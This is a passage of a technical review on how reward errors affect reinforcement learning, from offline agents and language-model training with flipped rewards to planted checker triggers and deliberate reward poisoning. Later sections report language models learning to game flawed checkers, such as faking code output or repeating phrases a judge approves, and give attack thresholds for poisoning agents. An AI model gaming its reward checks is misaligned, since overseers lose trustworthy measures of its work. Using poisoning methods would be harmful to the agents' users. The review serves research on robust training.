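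### The survival instinct in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, without trying any actions itself. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that on many standard datasets such agents behaved well even when every reward in training was zero or had the wrong sign. The paper attributes this to the caution of the algorithms combined with the way people collect the data.

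An offline agent cannot find out what happens after an action that is missing from its data, so many algorithms give such actions a low value. Suppose all rewards are zero, the agent receives a penalty of 1 when it leaves the data, and the discount factor is 0.99. A policy that leaves after 10 steps then has a value of −0.90, one that leaves after 100 steps has a value of −0.37, and one that never leaves has a value of 0. The agent therefore learns to stay within the data for as long as it can, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. If the data come from a one-legged robot that mostly hops without falling, the agent has to keep hopping to stay within the data.

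A cautious algorithm can produce good behavior even when the reward has the wrong sign. Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. After the sign change, the lowest possible discounted return is −100. If the algorithm assigns this value to everything outside the data, the agent prefers good hopping, which has a true reward of 0.9 per step and is now worth −90, to leaving the data. But if the data also contain a robot that shuffles along for 0.2 per step, shuffling is worth −20 and the agent will copy that instead. And if the algorithm treats a fall as the end of the episode, with a value of 0, the agent will prefer falling to both.

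Wrong rewards therefore do little harm only when nearly everything the agent can safely imitate is good. Li and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on the data, an agent trained with any of a whole class of wrong rewards does nearly as well as possible. They warn that this can distort benchmark results, because an agent can score well on such data even when its reward is wrong. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) later built a dataset for *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* so that an agent's score would reflect the quality of its reward.

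Pre-training gives a language model a source of good behaviour before any reward arrives, much as the recorded data does for the offline agent. The offline agent also has an incentive to stay close to its data, whereas a language model trained with random rewards writes new responses and can drift away from its pre-trained behaviour. This may be why the language model's results vary much more from run to run.

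A simulated robot that learns from scratch has neither advantage. Gu and colleagues' half-cheetah started from an untrained network and gathered its own data, so it had no existing ability for noisy rewards to bring out. If noise did help that robot, it must have done so in some other way, such as through exploration.

### How to tell where a gain comes from

The most direct way to check how much a reward contributed is to run a control with an uninformative reward and otherwise identical settings. The control can use coin-toss rewards for a language model, and zeros or reversed rewards for an offline agent. The difference between the real run and the control roughly measures the reward's contribution. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points in the real run and 21.4 in the control, a difference of 7.7 points, or about a quarter of the full gain.

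A fair comparison also requires a suitable prompt for the untrained model. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard format for a conversation, sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for this drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one when the untrained model's prompt includes a few worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning, since neither requires training.

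Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five different prompts, and its scores ranged from 49.4% to 68.8%. The highest score came from a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that printers use as filler. Compared with that baseline, random rewards added only 2 points, about one standard error for a test with 500 problems, and correct rewards added 9.7. The baseline is harsh because it is the best of five prompts on the test itself, and other meaningless prompts did not always help.

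Researchers should also test on problems written after the model's training data was collected, use more than one model family, and report the average of many seeds. The average matters most with random rewards, because when 32 runs drift, the best one can seem like a real improvement. The control tends to do worse on fresh problems, such as AIME 2025 and the generated arithmetic expressions.

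## How much random reward error can language-model training absorb?

Several research groups have corrupted a language model's rewards during training and then tested the model with an accurate checker. Most found that models still learn when a large share of the rewards is wrong, though they usually score a few points lower than models trained with clean rewards. The gap depends on the model, the task and how the errors are spread across responses. No model trained with randomly flipped rewards has convincingly outperformed one trained with clean rewards.

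### Flipping the reward for a whole question

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. The model wrote four responses to each problem, and with a set probability the program reversed the rewards of all four. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9% with clean rewards and 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of problems. At 50%, where J is zero, the model did not learn.

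The low starting point makes this tolerance look greater than it is. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the same model only for using stock phrases such as "we know that", without checking its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before the responses grew so long that they hit the length limit. Checking the answers added only about 5.6 points to the peak, and flipping the rewards on 40% of questions removed 3.8 of those points. The comparison is rough because a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points.

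In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a similar test with GRPO and more seeds. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of three unit tests it passed. The noise inverted every test result for a whole group of programs. The table gives the average score on 90 other problems at two fixed points late in training.

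| Groups flipped | Seeds | Score | Difference from clean, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 89.0 | |
| 10% | 6 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to 1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to 1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to 0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 35.5 | −53.5 (runs differed widely) |

With up to 20% noise, the measured loss is below 1 point, but the intervals allow a loss of about 3 points. The noise did not affect the reward's 0.25 penalty for a response without a code block, so the model could learn the right format at any noise level. This may be why the runs with 50% noise reached an average peak of 59.9, compared with 48.7 before training, even though the rest of the reward was unrelated to whether a program worked.

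Some models tolerate less error. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero. J was still 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. They attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning. If a model gets 5% of its answers right and the program flips 30% of rewards, 89% of the rewarded responses are wrong. Right answers still earn more on average, but training can fail before the model learns the difference. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 5% and did not collapse, so low initial accuracy cannot be the whole explanation.

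The fit between model and task seems to matter more than the model family. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing on mathematics from spurious rewards but improved on some logic tasks even with random ones. Plesner and colleagues found that a Llama 3.1 8B model's peak score on Python problems ranged from 64.3 to 67.8 across the noise rates they tried, compared with 65.8 for clean rewards.

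### Flipping the reward for single responses

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected that flipping them for single responses would only slow learning and hardly affect the final result. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, however, noise in single programs or test results did more harm than noise in whole groups. Flipping 10% of whole groups lowered peak scores by 0.9 points for Qwen3 8B and 0.5 for GLM4 9B, while noise affecting 10% of single programs or single test results lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these settings had only one or two seeds, but the losses also appeared at the last common evaluation, where they ranged from 2.0 to 4.9 points.

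J is 0.8 in all these cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If all 16 programs in the group are right, their rewards are equal before and after the flip, so the group has no effect on the model.

If a single flip rejects one of 16 correct programs, that program gets an advantage of −3.75, and the update makes it less likely. At a 10% flip rate, noise rejects at least one program in 81% of the groups in which every program is correct. These errors average out over many groups, but they make the updates noisier and become more common as the model improves.

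Real checkers probably fall between these two cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may account for some of that.

### Does J set the speed of learning?

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction that J sets the speed of learning and its sign sets the direction. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 programming problems, using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and flipped the rewards of individual responses. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

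The last column of the table uses their formula, adapted to groups of eight under the crude assumption that the model starts with a 12.8% chance of solving each problem.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Final accuracy | Gain as a share of the clean gain | Predicted initial speed, relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% | 61% |
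| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% | −158% | −8% |

For positive J, the prediction gets the order right and the sizes roughly right. It fails badly for J = −0.1, where it predicted a slow decline in accuracy, but accuracy fell almost to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a model may write longer responses as it gets worse. The training software gives zero reward to responses it cuts off, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

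The two rows with J = 0.3 show why false positives do more harm here. At the start, about 13 of 100 responses are right. With a false positive rate of 0.7, the checker rewards all 13 and 61 wrong ones. With a false negative rate of 0.7, it rewards only about four responses, but all four are right. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when rewards are rare, so those few responses have a large effect.

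This reasoning applies to hard tasks. If the model started with 87% of its answers right, the predictions would reverse, and false negatives would do more harm than false positives. The result does not fit the late-training rates that Rad and colleagues connect it with. Under those rates, errors shrink faster without false negatives, so the run with only false positives should have done better, but it did worse. The rates describe a model that is nearly always right, and this one still failed about four problems in five.

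The measured difference is 1.4 points, or about eight validation problems, so it needs confirmation. Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, but their experiment cannot settle the question because they applied noise to whole groups in a way that meant swapping the two rates had practically no effect on the distribution of advantages.

J also predicts speed less well in the experiment of Lv and colleagues. With rewards flipped for 40% of questions, J is 0.2, so learning should take about five times as long, yet accuracy levelled off within 150 steps. The optimiser may be one reason. Adam, a common choice, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a weaker average signal need not make the steps proportionally smaller. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), if an error depends on what the response contains, J may not predict even the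 kind of outcome.

### When a delay becomes a permanent loss

In the simplest theory, a model with a positive J eventually catches up with one trained on clean rewards. Rad and colleagues' models were still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have closed part of the gap. A model learning at 23% to 40% of the clean-reward speed would need roughly 2.5 to 4 times as many steps to make the same progress.

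More training steps do not help once a KL penalty balances the reward. Rad and colleagues show that under a strong penalty, the final gain over the starting model is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the observed rewards.

This may help explain why El Mansouri and colleagues measured much larger losses than the other groups. Random flips lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, according to Gupta and Joshi. Training ran for a fixed length, with a KL penalty and without the clipping rule. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so some of the loss probably came from the training setup.

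A delay caused by noise can also become permanent if the model starts to deteriorate before it has caught up. The Llama 3.1 8B model of Plesner and colleagues deteriorated even with clean rewards, peaking at 65.8 after about 60 steps and ending at 50.5.

Noise can also damage other abilities. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Cai, Wang and colleagues, uncorrected noise lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, from 73.9% to 43.9%. Longer training on the same noisy rewards seems unlikely to reverse that drop.

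### Noisy runs that scored higher

A few noisy runs beat their clean baselines. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 20% of questions, the model reached a higher peak score than with clean rewards on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They attribute this to fluctuation, which is plausible because one AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Plesner and colleagues also trained on GPQA questions, with one run per setting. The noisy runs peaked at 60.4% and 60.3%, and the clean run peaked at 60.0%. The larger gap is less than one of the 198 test questions. On the Python problems, GLM4 9B ended at 89.5 with 10% of groups flipped and 88.4 without noise. That gain is about 1.4 standard errors with three seeds each, and the noisy runs had a lower average peak than the clean runs. The best peak among the 25 combinations of false positive and false negative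 rates was 90.6, which is 0.6 standard deviations above the average clean peak.

The strongest candidate for a benefit from noise is the share of Python problems that Qwen3 8B solved completely in a single attempt. This share peaked at 84.1% with 10% of groups flipped, compared with 81.4% without noise. The gain is more than seven standard errors, but only because the two runs at each of these noise levels agreed closely, which could be luck. Three runs at 15% noise had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and with that much variation the gain would be only about two standard errors. Since 10% was the best of seven noise levels, a gain of that size is also more likely to appear by chance.

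The comparison may also have favoured noise. Most of the later noisy runs were evaluated every 10 steps and the clean runs every 20, which gave the noisy runs more chances to record a high peak. At fixed points in training and with more seeds, runs at this noise level had an average test score 0.6 points below that of clean runs. Plesner and colleagues do not claim that noise helped.

A benefit from noise is more plausible when the model gets 16 attempts at each problem. With 10% to 30% of groups flipped, the share of problems solved at least once peaked between 89.4% and 93.3%, compared with 89.4% for clean rewards. In Rad and colleagues' theory, GRPO gradually concentrates on one kind of right answer, and noise also slows this process. Noisy training could therefore keep the model's answers varied for longer. The evidence is thin, because all these comparisons use the same two clean runs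 and the largest difference amounts to between three and four problems.

El Mansouri and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones, and suggest that regularisation is why. Wang and colleagues found something similar on CartPole, where only corrected rewards seemed to outperform the true ones. The lack of a clipping rule may also explain the Llama result, because it may have worsened the clean run as well.

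### Less accurate reward models that train better policies

When a task has no clear right answer, reward models and judges replace the automatic checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that grades responses against a checklist. It is less accurate than specialised reward models on the benchmark RewardBench, but it trains better policies. Lv and colleagues cite *The accuracy paradox in RLHF* (2024) by Yanjun Chen and others, who similarly found that more accurate reward models did not always produce stronger language models.

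Part of the explanation may be that a benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of responses, while the policy learns from scores for its own responses. Another part is the variance of the scores. Accuracy depends only on whether the better response gets the higher score, but the size of the difference between the scores affects how much the policy changes.

Suppose one reward model always gives right answers 0.52 and wrong answers 0.48. A second gives right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, but swaps the two scores at random 20% of the time. The first always scores right answers above wrong ones, but the average gap between them is only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the second. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, a policy that starts with 20% right answers would end at 27% with the first reward model and 99% with the second.

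The second reward model trains the policy better because its scores have a larger scale, and its mistakes only make it less effective. Multiplying the first model's scores by 25 would make it the more effective of the two. GRPO largely removes such differences in scale by dividing by the standard deviation, so score variance should matter less in GRPO than in PPO.

Lv and colleagues tested three reward models, with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%, on open-ended requests. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 requests. The policy trained with the 85% model won a net 4% of comparisons against the one trained with the 75% model, and a net 25% or so against the one trained with the 65% model. The standard error can be as high as 7 points, so the 4% difference may be due to chance.

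The variance of the scores fell along with accuracy, from 0.194 to 0.116 and 0.067, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. Another test suggests that variance is not the only factor. When Lv and colleagues raised low scores with a bonus for reasoning phrases, the gap between the policies of the weakest and the best reward model shrank from 25% to 8%, even though the variance of the weakest model's scores fell slightly.

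These studies compare reward models that differ in more than their error rates. None of them improves a policy by adding random errors to a single reward model, so they are not evidence that noise helps. Low accuracy can also do harm, as in an experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, where training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

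### What corrections add

If the error rates are known, a program can correct the rewards or the updates. Correcting the rewards, called backward correction, uses the surrogate reward described earlier, which needs both error rates and becomes very noisy when J is small.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, $f_-$. One way to build it is to give an accepted response the weight $f_-$ and a rejected one the weight $f_- - 1$. The average weights are then

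$$\text{right: } (1-f_-)f_- + f_-(f_--1)=0,\qquad \text{wrong: } f_+f_- + (1-f_+)(f_--1)=-J .$$

The false positive rate, $f_+$, affects only the size of the average update, so the program does not need its value. The weights also stay between −1 and 1, however small J is.

Cai, Wang and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. With real checkers, their corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected right answers because of their format. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of real reward models from labelled examples, and their method gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with those models.

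When each response gets a single reward and J is positive, random flips do not change which policy earns the most. Any benefit from a correction with fixed error rates must therefore come from something else, such as larger steps or restoring the reward's weight relative to a KL penalty. A higher learning rate or a weaker penalty might give some of the same gain, so uncorrected training with those settings retuned would be a useful control.

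The same question arises in Sumyk and Kosovan's *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026). They trained an agent to operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. A model that reads images and text judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. They estimated the judge's error rates on separate tasks for each operating system, applied the backward correction and trained the agent with PPO.

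| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One model for all systems, raw rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One model for all systems, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One model per system, raw rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One model per system, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

With one model per system, the correction raised the success rate by an average of 5.1 points over raw rewards. But within one system, the correction only replaces the rewards 0 and 1 with two other fixed numbers, so the best policy stays the same apart from a small effect of discounting. The correction should matter more when one model learns all three systems, because the judge's error rates differ between them, but the average gain in that setting was only 1.6 points. Sumyk and Kosovan don't report how much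 results varied across seeds, so the 5.1-point gain could reflect a better reward scale or chance.

All these corrections assume that J is positive and that the error rates stay close to their estimates. Sumyk and Kosovan point out that the rates may change as the agent improves and reaches screens that the judge has not seen. The errors must also be random. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were the model's own mistakes. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) likewise reports that advanced training algorithms did not repair the damage from wrong reference answers.

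## Which kinds of reward corruption leave the later policy worse?

Language models tolerate a fair amount of random reward error, as long as right answers still receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average. Errors that depend on what the policy does are more dangerous, and can ruin a model even if they are rare when training starts.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer, but also accepts a wrong one with probability φ if it contains a certain word, the trigger. Responses with the word are right with probability $a$, and responses without it with probability $b$. Their average rewards are then

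$$\text{with the word: } a+\varphi(1-a),\qquad \text{without it: } b .$$

Training favours the word when the first average is higher, which happens if $\varphi > (b-a)/(1-a)$. Random flips cannot have this effect while J is positive, because the more accurate kind of response still earns more on average.

The error rate also changes during training. If 1% of wrong answers contain the word at first, the checker wrongly accepts at most 1% of them. As the word spreads, the share it accepts can rise to 100%. Every response in a GRPO group then gets the same reward, and the model stops learning from the group.

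Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models to add three to six long decimal numbers, and planted a different error in the checker for each run. Before training, each model got about one sum in five right. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on 500 new sums, marked without the planted errors.

| Error in the training checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
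|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain programming word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

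For the Qwen model, accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the score by 3.4 points, while the programming word lowered it by 85. The two words had such different effects because each came with a different way of answering. After the polite word, the models mostly reasoned correctly, but with the programming word they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also writes code and makes up its output, but on MATH-500 this habit was associated with better answers, so whether a habit is harmful depends on the task.

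The Qwen model, which learned the polite word, kept most of its ability. With 16 attempts per sum, it solved 90% of the sums at least once, compared with 91% after clean training. It had become less reliable because a wrong answer with the word received the same reward as a right one. The model that learned the programming word solved only 4% with 16 attempts.

Egashira and colleagues also made the programming word work only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower, and the Qwen model got worse before it began to recover after about 100 steps, but neither model ended in collapse. When it worked half the time, the models did not exploit the word, and training was only slightly slower than normal.

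The formula above suggests a plausible reason. The made-up code is almost never right, so $a$ is close to 0 and using the word earns more reward than answering honestly only if φ is greater than $b$. A trigger that always works therefore earns more until the model is perfect, while one that works half the time stops earning more once the model gets more than half of the sums right honestly.

### Predicting the damage

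Two properties of a trigger largely determine what happens: how often it appears before training, and how good the responses that contain it are. For the second, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage,

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^{*},$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger $t$, and $A_i^{*}$ is the advantage that an accurate checker would give response $i$. The value is positive if responses with the trigger are better than average, and negative if they are worse.

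To test this, they trained 51 models, each with a different short phrase as its trigger. They describe four cases in detail. The second-to-last column shows the product of the two properties.

| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |

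The two properties explain the results better separately than as a product. Gupta and Joshi summarise the result by saying that the drop in accuracy follows the product, but the two negative products are close together and their outcomes are very different. If the conditional advantage is positive, the phrase spreads along with right answers and accuracy levels off too low. If it is negative, the outcome depends on frequency. A common phrase takes over, as in the last row, where the model only repeated its instructions. A rarer one tends to disappear, probably because the model learns to solve the sums before it has met the error often enough to learn the phrase.

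All 51 phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about very rare triggers. The conditional advantage depends only on the true rewards, so it is the same however often the trigger works. It therefore can't explain why a trigger that works half the time does less harm, although Gupta and Joshi use it that way.

The overall error rate poorly predicts the damage. When the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, both models levelled off. When it accepted errors on only one side of this range, it made strictly fewer mistakes, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model towards answers that are always too high or always too low.

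Systematic rejections of right answers do much less harm, because the policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English, which at first included nearly all right answers. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write responses that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. If the checker instead rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, the policy can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing about those questions.

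These results come from one artificial task, but the main pattern held across three seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a model with 32 billion parameters. The pattern did not fully hold for a model already trained to follow instructions. That model never produced the programming word, so the error did not harm it.

### Errors that nobody planted

Gupta and Joshi describe several cases in which a policy learned to exploit a flaw already in its checker. One language-model judge tended to approve stock opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs became one such phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

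Other flaws are harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming problems whose unit tests accept some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these leaks raised the reward in training by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out tests changed by only 0.2, and the leaks did not grow over 800 training steps. A wrong program that passes one problem's tests rarely passes another's, so the policy probably had no general trick to learn.

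Occasional access to an accurate checker helps. In the arithmetic experiments, using one on every tenth step was enough that most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required an accurate checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger, but they learned to combine it with right answers.

Researchers also tried repairing the judge that caused the five collapses by fine-tuning it to reject known triggers. This cut average false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search found triggers that still fooled the repaired judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

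### Wrong labels and lost abilities

A reward error can lower accuracy without giving the policy anything to exploit. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang studied wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. They started from the incorrect labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that many were actually correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After removing 16.4% of the dataset, they had 12,769 problems with labels that were almost certainly wrong.

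Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower after training with 10% wrong labels than after clean training, and 9.8 points lower with 100% wrong labels.

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from labels that are all wrong, when it learns nothing if the program reverses half of its rewards. But the two kinds of noise are not comparable at the same rate. Reversing the rewards for a question pays for every wrong answer, while a wrong label pays for just one. On a mislabelled question the false negative rate is 1, and the false positive rate $f_+$ is the share of wrong responses that happen to match the label. J is then $-f_+$. If half of the labels are wrong, and $f_+$ is 0.2 on those questions, the average J over all questions is

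$$\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times(-0.2)=0.4,$$

whereas it is zero if the program reverses the rewards for half of the questions.

When all the labels are wrong, J is negative, and the simplest theory predicts collapse. Instead, the model did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The wrong answers differ from question to question, so the main thing the model can carry over to new problems is how to present an answer.

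The damage is easy to miss during training. Average rewards were 149% higher with wrong labels than with right ones, because the wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model is rewarded for its old mistakes and has less incentive to explore other answers. Its responses became shorter and less varied. It beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but with several attempts it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems.

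Labels that were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 were worse still, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% below its starting accuracy. By contrast, Shao and colleagues had found that coin-toss rewards raised the same model's MATH-500 score. Unlike a coin toss, a random label can reward only a whole number in that range, so the few rewards went mainly to lucky guesses.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of the reference queries. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original labels. Since they used a corrected test set, errors in the test are unlikely to explain the gap.

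Some losses occur outside the trained task, such as the 30-point drop in school science that followed noisy training on mathematics. Losses can also occur within the task without lowering the average score. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models that learned from their own majority answers. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, although average accuracy stayed level or rose.

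### What an agent can learn from a corrupted reward

The examples so far raise the question of whether a cleverer agent could work out which rewards are wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, show that this is impossible without further assumptions. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the agent observes

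$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big),$$

where $C_s$ is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. The error in a state is always the same, so going back to the state does not average it out. Their example is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

The proof pairs every possible world with its mirror image. In the mirror world, a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$, and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards as before. The agent therefore behaves in the same way in both worlds. Over $t$ steps its true returns add up to

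$$G+G^{-}=t .$$

A robot that earns 90% of the maximum in one world earns 10% in the other. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the highest regret any agent could have. This is a no-free-lunch theorem, meaning no method does well in every possible world. It assumes that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, so as far as the robot can tell, the shower might really be the right place to stand.

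Regret can be high even under milder assumptions. Everitt and colleagues construct problems with $n$ suspect states in which the long-run regret per step is $1-1/n$, even though at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. With 100 suspect states, the regret is 0.99, where the maximum possible reward is 1. This holds both for an agent that trusts its rewards and for one that knows about the corruption and reasons about it correctly. Both settle in the state that looks best, which may be corrupt.

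An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets a report about a state's reward only when it is in that state. The solution is to let the agent also learn about a state while it is in other states. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. If at most $q$ states give false information, the agent can learn a state's true reward when it receives reports from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. With one unreliable state, reports from three states are enough, because at least two of them must be right.

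This solution works only if errors depend on where the agent is. If everyone is wrong about showers, including the person in the kitchen, more reports only repeat the mistake.

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that cannot get better information. It can pick a state at random from all those with an observed reward above some threshold and stay there, instead of choosing the state with the highest observed reward. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and the other assumptions hold, its regret per step is at most about 0.06. Randomness protects the agent here only because it is in the choice of state. With zero-mean noise in the rewards, the shower would still have the highest average reward, so the agent would still end up there.

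### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can target reward errors at the actions where they do the most damage. In the basic setting of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker wants a Q-learning agent to learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. The attacker knows the agent's current Q-value estimates and can change each reward by up to Δ.

A persistent change of Δ per step can shift a value estimate by at most $\Delta+\gamma\Delta+\gamma^2\Delta+\dots=\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose the best action is worth $g$ more than the next best. To reverse their order, the attacker has to lower one estimate and raise the other by a total of at least $g$. The agent is therefore safe in the long run if, with $g$ the smallest such gap in any state,

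$$\Delta<\frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attack can succeed if Δ exceeds $(1+\gamma)g/2$, where $g$ is now the largest gap the attacker has to overcome. In their example, an agent walks along a row of five squares to a goal, and the attacker wants it to walk into the wall at the other end. The gap is about 0.14 and γ is 0.9, so the agent is safe below 0.0069 and the attack can succeed above 0.132. Attacks with a limit of 0.1 also worked in their tests, so the upper threshold is not exact. It follows from the formula that one defence is to design rewards so that good actions are worth much more than bad ones, compared with what an attacker could add.

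Adaptive attacks, which respond to the agent's current estimates, can take far fewer steps than fixed ones. A fixed attack works only once the agent happens to visit the states that matter, and in a long row of squares the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of squares. An adaptive attacker uses temporary rewards to steer the agent there. In the example, a fixed attack that could change each reward by at most 0.2 needed about 9,430 steps, while an adaptive one with a limit of 1 needed about 30. This speed requires larger changes to single rewards. With a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no faster than fixed ones.

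Attackers can make the learned policy worse without knowing the learning algorithm. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked DQN, PPO, SAC and other algorithms while seeing only the states, actions and rewards. They limited the size of each reward change and the number of steps they changed, but still lowered the agents' performance significantly in most cases. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) steered such agents towards policies chosen in advance.

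Xu and colleagues describe a baseline attack that adds the same amount to the reward at random times, and they find it inefficient. This is expected, because on average the attack adds a constant to every reward, which changes the best policy only if episodes differ in length. An attacker with the same budget does more harm by changing rewards only after certain actions.

Some environments are hard to poison even if the agent has no special defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this when rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. The test is whether an attacker can make the policy it wants strictly the best by changing only the rewards for other actions. If so, the agent soon stops trying those actions, and the corruption needed per episode falls towards zero. If not, the attacker has to keep corrupting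 rewards, and the total corruption grows in proportion to the length of training.

The second case can arise in a choice between three actions, A, B and M, where M's features are exactly halfway between those of A and B. In a linear model, M's reward must then be the average of the other two, so M can never be better than both. An attacker who wants the learner to choose M has to keep supplying rewards that contradict the model. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to linear approximations of standard simulated tasks. It predicted which tasks were easier to poison, although the guarantee does not apply to the original tasks.

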